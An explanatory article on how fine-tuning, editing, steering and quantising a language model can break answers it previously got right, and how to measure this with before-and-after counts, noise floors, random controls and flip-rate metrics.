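# Side effects of fine-tuning, editing and steering a language model on answers it already got right

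## Changing a model and what happens to its correct answers

People keep changing language models after training ends. For example, a company might train a general model further on its own support tickets, or a researcher might overwrite one outdated fact. They are usually trying to correct errors, and they often succeed, but a change that corrects some answers tends to make others wrong that were right before. The average score alone doesn't show this loss, which is called regression (as in software, when an update breaks a feature that used to work), negative flips, or forgetting.

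### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to the next layer. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the model uses the same ones to answer every question. GPT-2 XL, an old and small model that researchers have often used for experiments, has 1.5 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

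Activations are the numbers that the network computes from one particular text on the way to an answer. They exist only while the model runs. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own long list of numbers, a vector, and each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as a plain sum:

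vector after this layer = vector after the previous layer + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the final vector of the last one. An intervention can change the weights, which alters the activations for every text that passes through them, or change the activations directly, which leaves the weights as they were.

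### Four ways to change a finished model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. This training adjusts the model's weights, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. The safety report gives the example of a general model trained further on a large collection of radiological images.

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA update has 65,536. The rank can be as low as one, as in the LoRA runs that *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses for comparison. If the adapter is kept separate, removing it restores the original model.

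Editing aims to change a single fact. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, alters one weight matrix in a middle layer so that the model's internal representation of a subject retrieves new information. In their example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The method first searches for a vector that makes the model produce the new fact, then uses a formula to store the fact while disturbing the matrix's other associations as little as possible.

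Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. In the simplest method, described in *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), the developer runs the model on contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" and subtracts one set of activations from the other to get the steering vector. During generation, the developer multiplies this vector by a number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations at chosen layers.

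(Rewording the prompt also changes the answers, of course, but it leaves the model itself alone.)

Ostermann and colleagues compare fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape and steering to bending the path that one run takes through it. They credit steering with high specificity, meaning little spillover into unrelated behaviour, but warn that a model's internal directions overlap, so steering one trait can change another. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models, and found that side effects were common. A steering vector is easy to switch off, but someone has to notice the side effects first.

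### Four outcomes for every question

Detecting side effects requires comparing the model before the change (the baseline model) with the model after fine-tuning, editing or steering (the changed model). An evaluator gives both models the same test items and marks each answer right or wrong. An answer can stay right or stay wrong. One that goes from wrong to right is a fixed answer, and one that goes from right to wrong is a broken answer.

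Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give examples of answers that went from right to wrong between two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open model family. Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, which was the correct option, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In a word problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. Qwen2.5 gave the correct weekly total of $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the total for one weekday plus Saturday.

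Now suppose a test of 1,000 questions, of which the baseline model gets 800 right. After the change the model gets 820 right. Behind those two totals the items might have moved like this:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 stayed right | 60 broken | 800 |
| Wrong before | 80 fixed | 120 stayed wrong | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

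A reader of the accuracy score sees a rise from 80% to 82%, a gain of two points, and nothing else. Four further numbers describe the movement underneath:

- The fix rate is the number of fixed answers divided by all answers that were wrong before: 80 of 200, or 40%.
- The break rate is the number of broken answers divided by all answers that were right before: 60 of 800, or 7.5%.
- The net change is fixed minus broken answers: 80 − 60 = 20. Divided by the 1,000 items, it gives the two points of accuracy.
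- Churn is fixed plus broken answers, divided by the number of items: 140 of 1,000, or 14%.

The fix rate and the break rate have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other is not useful. If a model originally got 200 questions wrong and 800 right, a fix rate of 40% and a break rate of 7.5% mean that the change fixed 80 answers and broke 60, a net gain of only 20. Another measure is the share of the changed model's errors that are new, which here is 60 of 180, or a third.

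The change in accuracy reflects only the number of answers fixed minus the number broken. A rise from 800 to 820 correct answers out of 1,000 could come from fixing 20 answers and breaking none, for churn of 2%. It could also come from fixing all 200 wrong answers and breaking 180 right ones, for churn of 38%. Someone deciding whether to ship the model would want to know which happened.

Marking answers right or wrong is a simplification. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) sort items into the same four groups but argue that a switch from one wrong answer to another also matters, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. For tasks such as summarising, which have no single right answer, they compare each item's quality score before and after the model changes.

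### Why a broken answer can cost more than a fixed one gains

The net change in accuracy is not enough to judge a change to a model, because people and software come to rely on the answers that were right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

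In an experiment run as a game, paid online workers judged 150 objects, one after another, as defective or not. For each object, they could accept the advice of an AI that was right 80% of the time or do the job themselves, which guaranteed a correct answer but earned no reward. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced errors on objects that the AI used to get right, the teams of worker and AI did worse than teams that had received no update. When the update introduced no new errors, the teams did better.

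The game exaggerates the harm from new errors, because workers lost four times as much by accepting wrong advice as they earned by accepting right advice, and they could not anticipate new errors. Similar conditions might apply to a medical tool with a habitual user, though they don't apply to a trivia app.

### Where the concern came from

Software engineers have long rerun old tests after each update to catch anything that has stopped working. The same worry arose in machine learning about systems that companies retrain repeatedly. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, mostly at Google, studied successive versions of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. They proposed measuring churn, the share of items on which two versions' predictions differ, and pointed out that a rise in accuracy from 90% to 91% is compatible with churn anywhere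 from 1% to 19%. Churn includes answers that were fixed, answers that were broken and, when there are more than two categories, changes from one wrong answer to another.

Three years later, Bansal and colleagues borrowed the term "backward compatible" from software. Their compatibility score is the share of previously correct answers that are still correct after the change, which is 740 of 800, or 92.5%, in the 1,000-question example. The score was far lower for a simple model they trained to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The second version was clearly better overall, but it got wrong 60% of the cases that the first had got right.

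The terms "positive flip" and "negative flip" come from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly between fixed and broken answers, replacing one network with the other breaks about one in twenty of all test answers without improving accuracy. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied how to update stored predictions, such as the tags that make a photo collection searchable. Better tags on other people's photos don't help an owner whose searches stop working, so the researchers let a broken answer count for more than a fixed one.

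Text classifiers behaved much the same way. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of BERT, an early language model, on standard language tasks. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, moving to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points, but 2.82% of all answers went from right to wrong. Changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, turned between 2.3% and 4.2% of answers from right to wrong on the four tasks they listed. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) extended the work to tasks where the output is a structure instead of one label, and found that up to three in ten of the new model's errors were ones the old model had not made.

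These percentages are probably a poor guide to what fine-tuning, editing or steering will break in a given model. Nearly all of them compare two models from separate training runs, and Yan and colleagues note that separate runs can produce very different models even from identical data. A fine-tuned, edited or steered model starts from the baseline's weights, so there is less reason to expect unrelated answers to change, although the same method of counting still applies.

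Work on image classifiers continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), but most research on the question now concerns large language models. Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple studied what happens when a developer replaces the underlying model and retrains its task adapters. They found that some previously correct answers became wrong across a varied set of models and tasks, even when the developer trained the adapters the same way.

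In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked how much of this is chance. He put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two versions of a small open model from Meta, ten times each, and counted only changes too large to be explained by random variation in the answers. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with the newer version reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. (Other counts in the paper are about 16% and 13.5%, and the two sets are not reconciled, but the losses nearly match the gains in both.) The newer version improved in law, economics and psychology but got worse in physics, which the overall score does not show. Cacioli recommends publishing churn alongside accuracy.

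The same count of lost correct answers is now also applied to changes other than version updates. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies it to a model that works with images and text and gains the option of declining to answer. The model's answers stay the same, so a correct one is lost only if the model withholds it. The method sets its threshold for declining by how many correct answers would be lost.

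## Setting up a before-and-after comparison

Most of the work in a before-and-after comparison is choosing test items where damage could appear and keeping everything except the fine-tuning, edit or steering the same between the two runs. Counting fixed and broken answers is easy once both models have been run on the same items.

### Choosing the test items

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, as Meng and colleagues did. A model could pass a test of the edited statement alone by learning one sentence, so the test also needs rewordings, such as "Which city should I fly to if I want to see the Space Needle?" It should also include close neighbours, which resemble the target but should not change. For example, the model should still place Pike Place Market in Seattle. Finally, the test needs to cover unrelated abilities and behaviours, such as arithmetic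 or refusing dangerous requests. The neighbours and the unrelated items together form the guard set, which shows what the change breaks.

Tests of fine-tuning and steering need the same kinds of items. For example, if a steering vector is meant to stop a model from agreeing with whatever the user says, the neighbours are prompts in which the user is right and the model should still agree.

If an evaluator picks as targets the questions that the baseline model has just got wrong, some will be questions it missed by chance. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time and happens to miss it once has a 60% chance of getting it right on the next run with no change at all, and the evaluator will count that correct answer as a fix. Cacioli saw a related pattern between model versions, where questions with low baseline accuracy mostly improved and questions with high baseline accuracy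 mostly got worse. The evaluator can avoid this bias by selecting targets with one baseline run and taking the "before" answers from a fresh one.

### Keeping the test separate from the build

The test items must not include anything the developer used to build or tune the change, whether as training examples or to choose a setting. If a developer tries eight steering strengths and keeps the one that does the least damage on some test, part of that strength's good result on the test is luck.

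Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how often such choices hold on new examples. Raj steered seven behaviours up and down in four small open models, for 56 combinations in all. Raj used one set of examples to build each vector, another to choose the layer and strength, and a third to test the result. Three multiple-choice tests, of knowledge, science and common sense, also had separate items for choosing the strength and for checking it. For each combination, Raj picked the strength that moved the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of the three tests by more than one percentage point, and then kept it fixed.

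Only 24 combinations had a usable strength above zero. On fresh items, 23 of the 24 still moved the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the one-point limit. Some of these failures may not reflect real damage, because Raj required the pessimistic end of each 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit, which is hard to achieve with around 1,200 to 1,500 questions per test. With a three-point limit, 44 of 55 passed the ability check.

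The guard set should also include abilities that nobody consulted while tuning. At Raj's three-point limit, accuracy on grade-school maths problems, which had played no part in choosing the strengths, fell by 10 points on average. (Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations.)

### Choosing abilities with CapTrack

Nobody can test everything, so a checklist helps. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built one from 28 existing benchmarks and sorted what a model does into three groups.

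| Group | Question | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What can the model do when prompted well? | Knowledge, maths, code, reasoning, using a given text, avoiding made-up claims, and coping with rewording, new domains and other languages |
| WILL | What does it do by default? | Answering or refusing, how much it covers, length, hedging and formatting |
| HOW | How reliably does it carry out instructions? | Following constraints, valid output formats, tool use, consistency over several turns, long documents and citations |

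They also adapted some benchmarks to measure things that ordinary scores miss. Another model reworded questions without changing their meaning, and every model under test got the same rewordings. Some questions required an answer in a strict data format. In one test, they cut the last 100 tokens off a long prompt, which removed the question, to see how the model would handle an incomplete request.

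Thede and colleagues trained seven open models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data and expressed each score as a percentage change from the original model. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on instruction following. Its score for working in other languages fell by 16.4%, which an evaluator who tested only knowledge and instruction following would have missed.

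Models with an average change near zero often had substantial losses in particular groups, especially in robustness, default behaviour and consistency over several turns. Measuring one ability also can't replace measuring another, because two thirds of the pairs of measures had a correlation weaker than 0.3. Under matched conditions, training a model to imitate example answers lowered scores by 12.7% on average, while training it on pairs of better and worse answers lowered them by less than 3%.

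CapTrack's percentages are relative to a model's starting score, so stronger models look more stable when scores fall by the same number of points. A fall of four points is a 5% loss for a model that started at 80 and a 10% loss for one that started at 40. Some changes in the WILL group aren't damage, since a law firm, for example, might prefer shorter answers. CapTrack also compares scores rather than individual answers, so an evaluator who borrows its list of abilities still has to count fixed and broken answers item by item.

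### Keeping everything else the same

Both models need identical prompts, down to the spacing. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 tasks that required calling a software function. They varied the prompts in harmless ways, such as removing extra spaces or adding a line telling the model to use the tools when needed. Average accuracy hardly moved, but the variations changed which tasks the models passed.

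The answer parser, the program that extracts the answer from a model's output, must also stay the same and work for both models. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write "B" where it used to write "The answer is B", a strict parser may record a broken answer when only the wording has changed. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 30% of the smallest model's failures were malformed outputs rather than wrong choices, so unreadable answers are worth counting separately. For multiple-choice questions, Thede and colleagues extract the option letter, and if the output has an unexpected form, they ask a language model whether it matches the correct answer.

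A language model used as a grader adds its own noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two grader models repeatedly judged which of the same two answers was better, and about 14% of their verdicts changed between runs.

Decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token, are easy to copy between runs. Tests usually set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. In theory this gives the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In a common 16-bit number format, the two orders it shows give different totals, while in 32-bit format they give the same total.

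Servers process several requests together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order in which the graphics chip adds numbers depends partly on the batch size, and a different order can change the rounding. This usually has no visible effect, but when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them, and all the text that follows can then differ.

Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a 2024 maths contest was 9 points in 16-bit format and zero in 32-bit. On a larger set of 500 maths problems, the 16-bit standard deviation was about 1 point. Yuan and colleagues recommend either doing several runs with random sampling or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero.

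An evaluator should keep the chip, number format, serving software, batch size and maximum answer length the same before and after the change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to check the whole set-up for steering, which is to run the model through the steering code with the strength set to zero. Any difference from the original answers then comes from the software. An adapter whose weights are all zero would provide the same check for fine-tuning.

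### The noise floor

Even with these precautions, some answers will differ between two runs of an unchanged model. These changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong make up the noise floor, and a simple calculation gives its size.

Suppose an unchanged model answers an item correctly with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. It looks like a broken answer if the first run is right and the second is wrong:

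probability of a false break = p × (1 − p)

If an unchanged model answers an item correctly with probability p on each independent run, a false fix (wrong, then right) has probability (1 − p) × p, the same as a false regression (right, then wrong). At p = 0.6 each has probability 0.24, so the two runs disagree nearly half the time. Each probability peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 at p = 0.95 and to zero for items the model always or never gets right.

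For a whole test, the expected number of false breaks is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all items. Overall accuracy doesn't determine this sum. Consider three models that all score 80% on average on 1,000 questions:

- One always gets the same 800 questions right. It produces no false breaks.
- One gets 700 right every time and 100 wrong every time, and has an even chance on the other 200. It produces 200 × 0.25 = 50 false breaks on average.
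- One has an 80% chance on every question. It produces 1,000 × 0.16 = 160.

In the earlier example, there were 60 broken answers on 1,000 questions. With the second of these models, an evaluator should expect about 50 broken answers even if the model is left unchanged, so 60 would be weak evidence of damage.

Subtracting the floor from the count is not quite right, though. If the change moves an item's probability from p to q, the chance of a break is p × (1 − q) and the chance of a fix is q × (1 − p). With p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, breaks appear 18% of the time and fixes 28%, so the break rate is below the floor of 24%. The fix rate minus the break rate is always q − p, so noise inflates churn but does not bias the net change.

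The floor can be measured with the least compute by running the baseline twice and counting the answers that switch between right and wrong. Half of that count estimates the number of false breaks. More runs give a better estimate for each item. If the baseline gets an item right with probability p, the chance of a false break on that item is p × (1 − p). When it gets the item right c times in K runs, c × (K − c) / (K × (K − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of that chance. For example, six right out of ten gives 0.27.

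Running the changed model repeatedly as well lets you compare p with q for each item. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) ran successive commercial models 50 times per question and found 457 reliable changes on individual questions. The same statistical test found none of them with one run per model.

### How large the floor is in practice

Rerunning an unmodified model can leave all its answers unchanged. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) reran a model, varying only the batch size and the order of the test items, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. The conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because the test used 32-bit arithmetic, a single device, and a small model that picks from listed options and writes no text. Khan and Tiwari call the result a lower bound on what a change of runtime would add.

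In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two larger models that also pick from listed options, on 2,400 questions. Raising the batch size from 1 to 8 changed 8 decisions in one model and 15 in the other. Switching to different serving software changed 6 to 16, and restarting the server with the same settings changed 0 to 22. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, a deliberate change that saves memory, changed 84 to 139. One repeat may not be enough to measure this noise, since three starts of the same server gave differences of 4, 22 and 22 decisions between pairs. Blagojevich and Sunderland advise repeating more than once and reporting the largest difference.

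The noise floor, meaning the share of verdicts that change between runs of an unchanged model, is often higher when the model writes out its reasoning or uses tools, because there are more places for two runs to diverge. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on 200 maths problems at temperature zero, and 9 answers went from right to wrong while 6 went from wrong to right. When it sent the problems strictly one at a time, 2% of the verdicts still changed. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 200 questions about a scientific simulator four times each, and was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 118 of them. A floor measured on one model and test is therefore of little use for a different model or test.

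The calculation also assumes that runs differ only by independent chance. If a provider's service was degraded during one run, many answers could get worse together, and *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) points out that two runs cannot separate this from ordinary noise. Running both models at the same time helps. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tested coding agents, put the baseline in the same job queue as every set of candidates. On the larger set of tasks, the baseline succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the next.

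### Comparing with a random change of the same size

A break rate well above the noise floor shows that the change broke answers, but any change of that size might have done the same. To find out, an evaluator can apply a random change of equal size and run the same test.

For steering, this means drawing a random vector, scaling it to the length of the steering vector and adding it at the same layer with the same strength. For fine-tuning or editing, it means adding random numbers to the weights:

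randomly changed weights = W + ‖ΔW‖ × Z / ‖Z‖

Here W is a baseline weight matrix, ΔW is the real change to W, Z is a matrix of random numbers, and ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the same form but sets the size as a fraction of W's size.

If a random change of the same size breaks about as many answers as the intended change, the size of the change is enough to explain the damage. If it breaks far fewer, the damage depends on the direction of the change. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) made a similar comparison by removing parts of a change. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on new facts until it lost old ones, then removed the single strongest component from each weight update. Accuracy on the old facts returned nearly to its original level. Removing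 a random component of the same size did not restore it, so the loss depended on that particular part of the update.

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by different amounts, because the model is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Raj therefore used three controls: random vectors of the same length as the real ones, vectors built from the same examples with the positive and negative labels shuffled, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12 points on average, while all three controls had an effect near zero. Raj scored the controls only on the target behaviour, so anyone studying side effects should also run them on the guard set.

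One random vector is not enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 points at the two highest strengths. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors, which is still a small sample.

A random control also can't rule out that another meaningful vector would have had the same effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the vector for the intended task scored 0.54 on a scale of steering effect in a Qwen model. A random vector scored only 0.18, but three non-random comparison vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. In a Llama model, the intended vector scored far higher than all the others. A vector built for an unrelated behaviour is therefore a useful extra control.

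## Counting fixed and broken answers

Many published comparisons report only overall accuracy before and after the change, without item-by-item results. Simple algebra gives the largest number of broken answers consistent with those two scores.

### What two accuracy scores leave open

Let N be the number of test items, R₀ the number right before the change, R₁ the number right after it, F the number of fixed answers and B the number of broken ones. The changed model's right answers are the baseline's, minus the broken ones, plus the fixed ones:

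R₁ = R₀ − B + F

F − B = R₁ − R₀

The change in score equals the number of fixed answers minus the number of broken ones, so the scores alone don't determine either number. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where the score rises from 800 to 820, fixed answers outnumber broken ones by 20.

There are still limits. Every broken answer was right before, so B can't exceed R₀. Every broken answer is wrong now, so B can't exceed N − R₁, the number of errors the changed model makes. And if the score fell, at least that many answers must have broken:

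max(0, R₀ − R₁) ≤ B ≤ min(R₀, N − R₁)

In the example, the changed model makes 180 errors, so between 0 and 180 answers may have broken, for a break rate between 0% and 22.5%.

The upper limit on broken answers is usually the number of errors after the change, so it shrinks as the changed model gets better. If the changed model gets 990 of 1,000 questions right, at most ten answers can have broken. If a model gets 600 right both before and after the change, up to 400 can have broken.

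Scores by subject help a little, because they can raise the lower limit on the number of broken answers. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are about law and half about physics, and the law score rises from 400 to 440 while the physics score falls from 400 to 380. At least 20 physics answers must have broken. The upper limit is still 180, because up to 60 law answers and 120 physics answers could have broken.

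*Correction and Corruption* (2026) applies this reasoning to figures that Huang and colleagues reported for GPT-4. When the model reviewed its own answers to 200 maths word problems, its score fell from 191 to 183, so it broke at least eight right answers. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it fixed at most nine and broke at most 17. In another version of the experiment, the model revised only the answers known to be wrong, and its score rose from 191 to 195. It could not break any right answers in that version, so it fixed exactly four wrong ones.

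The same kind of limit applies to any selective change. If a steering vector acts on only some inputs, then apart from noise it can break only the answers the model already got right on those inputs. Without such a restriction, an evaluator needs the item-by-item results.

Two methods with similar accuracy can break very different numbers of correct answers. Träuble and colleagues used 16 successive image classifiers to update the labels of 25,000 images. Always taking the newest classifier's label gave a final accuracy of 79.2% and changed a correct label to a wrong one 24,214 times. Taking a majority vote of all the classifiers so far gave 78.9% and did so 7,352 times.

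### Four measures of breakage

Researchers convert the number of broken answers into several different rates. The four main ones are below, calculated for the 1,000-question example with 60 broken answers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative flip rate | B ÷ N | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |
| Negative flip impact | B ÷ (N − R₁) | 60 ÷ 180 = 33.3% |
| Backward trust compatibility | (R₀ − B) ÷ R₀ | 740 ÷ 800 = 92.5% |
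| Backward error compatibility | (N − R₁ − B) ÷ (N − R₁) | 120 ÷ 180 = 66.7% |

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* introduced negative flip impact, the share of the changed model's errors that are new. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defined the two compatibility scores. Backward trust compatibility is the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues under a new name.

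All four measures use the same count, B, and differ only in whether they divide it by the number of all items, of answers that were right before, or of answers that are wrong now. Backward trust compatibility is 100% minus the break rate, and backward error compatibility is 100% minus the negative flip impact.

This makes it possible to check published figures against each other. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random seed. They report an average accuracy of 70.5%, trust compatibility of 94.5% and error compatibility of 78.3%. The trust score implies that 5.5% of the right answers broke, or 3.9% of all items. The error score implies that 21.7% of the errors were new, or 6.4% of all items. Both percentages count the items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they can't both be correct.

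"Negative flip rate" is also ambiguous. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, but Sheng and Lu divide by the answers that were right before, so their negative flip rate is what others would call the break rate. In the example, the two rates are 6% and 7.5%, which are close enough for the difference to go unnoticed. If the baseline gets only 100 of 1,000 questions right and the changed model gets 60 of those wrong, the two rates are 6% and 60%. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study of how models' answers depend on the way a question is presented, divides by all items and warns that a rate among initially correct answers needs its own label.

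Dividing by all items has a further drawback, which is that the rate can never be higher than the changed model's error rate. A low figure may just mean that the model makes few errors of any kind. Yan and colleagues therefore also compare it with the rate they would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated:

relative negative flip rate = negative flip rate ÷ (accuracy before × error rate after)

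In the example this is 6% ÷ (80% × 18%), or about 42%. It was 30% for two image classifiers that Yan and colleagues trained separately with the same design and data. By that standard, 60 broken answers would be a lot for a fine-tuned model, which starts from the baseline's weights.

Negative flip impact has a stranger problem, because it gets worse when a change fixes more errors. Suppose three changes to the same baseline each break 60 answers but fix different numbers:

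| Fixed | Right after | Negative flip rate | Trust compatibility | Negative flip impact | Error compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 | 6% | 92.5% | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| 80 | 820 | 6% | 92.5% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 200 | 940 | 6% | 92.5% | 100% | 0% |

The change that fixes all 200 old errors is the best of the three, but it has the worst possible negative flip impact because the only errors left are new ones. The negative flip rate and trust compatibility don't count fixes, so each is the same whether a change fixes every old error or none. All four measures should be reported with the number of fixed answers.

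The share of errors that are new can still matter. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a very accurate model can have high trust compatibility even if most of its remaining errors are new, and that people or software may already work around the old ones. In their hypothetical example, a finance department scans receipts and blocks known fake company names such as "G00gle llc." An update makes the scanner more accurate overall but also makes it read zeros as the letter O, so the fake name comes out as "Google llc." and passes.

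The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions when the same update is scored in smaller units. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression* compared two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. When whole sentences were counted, replacing one parser with the other gave a negative flip rate of 3.8% and a negative flip impact of 11%. When single words were counted, the flip rate fell to 2.1% but the impact rose to 26%. The new parser makes a mistake in about a third of sentences but gets only about 8% of words wrong, so a small number of broken words is a large share of its errors. An evaluator faces the same choice with any long output, which can be marked as a whole or in parts.

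### Why fixed and broken answers can nearly balance

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a large language model can lose correct answers while its accuracy barely changes. They studied compression, mainly quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about 2% of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. They call these switches "flips", and their flip percentage is the same as churn. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused very few flips. When they removed a model's last layers a few at a time, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge barely changed at first, while churn rose almost in a straight line.

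This near-balance is puzzling, because random changes should break far more answers than they fix. Most models get more answers right than wrong on these tests, so a random change is more likely to affect a right answer. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer breaks it, but a random change to a wrong answer has only a one in three chance of fixing it.

Dutta and colleagues base their explanation on the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. When the gap is small, a slight disturbance can swap the two. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average gap on the knowledge test was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of this model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer changes, it becomes right somewhat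 more than a third of the time, because the options are not equally likely.

These rates do not guarantee a balance, however. Apply them to a test of 1,000 questions on which a model gets 500 right. About 25 answers break and 66 wrong answers change, so the two sides balance if 38% of those 66 land on the right option, which is plausible. If the model gets 800 right, 40 answers break but only about 26 wrong answers change. Even if every one of them became right, there would be a net loss. (The rates themselves would probably be lower on an easier test. Dutta and colleagues found less churn where accuracy was higher.)

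The effect of compression resembles noise, while fine-tuning, editing and steering push the model in a chosen direction, so there is no particular reason to expect these three methods to fix as many answers as they break. Churn is a sensible single score for a compressed model because the model should behave like the original. Fine-tuning is usually meant to fix answers, which raises churn, so an evaluator has to report fixed and broken answers separately.

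Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Two versions of a model rarely give identical wrong answers in free text, so nearly every question that both get wrong would count as a change. For multiple-choice tests, they think users may care less about such changes, but including them would have raised the totals by roughly 20% to 40%. Träuble and colleagues also assign no penalty to these changes, for simplicity.

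Churn may matter even when accuracy stays the same. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade conversations on a ten-point scale, and the largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.4 to 7.0 under the 4-bit scheme. When they read the replies themselves, they found more mistakes and more ignored instructions. They describe churn as only a warning, which may or may not mean worse performance in use, and they call their own reading subjective.

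### Steering the choice to use a tool

Multiple-choice tests score an answer only as right or wrong, but it often matters which wrong answer the model gives. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied whether a model responds to a request by calling a software tool, asking for missing information, answering directly or declining. They steered several small open models to correct this choice and recorded which option the model chose each time after steering.

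Li and Li first list a model's common confusions, such as calling a tool when it should decline. For each confusion, they build a steering vector and train a small classifier, called a router, to detect from the model's activations when the model is about to make that error. The model runs again with the vector added only when the router fires, so these are the touched cases. Otherwise, the original decision stands.

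For Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the router fired on 293 test decisions:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (200) | Right | 107 |
| | A different error | 46 |
| | The same error | 47 |
| Right (93) | Still right | 41 |
| | Broken | 52 |

The net change is 107 − 52 = 55 more right decisions. A random vector of the same size gave a net gain of only 14. Much of the gain therefore depends on the vector's direction.

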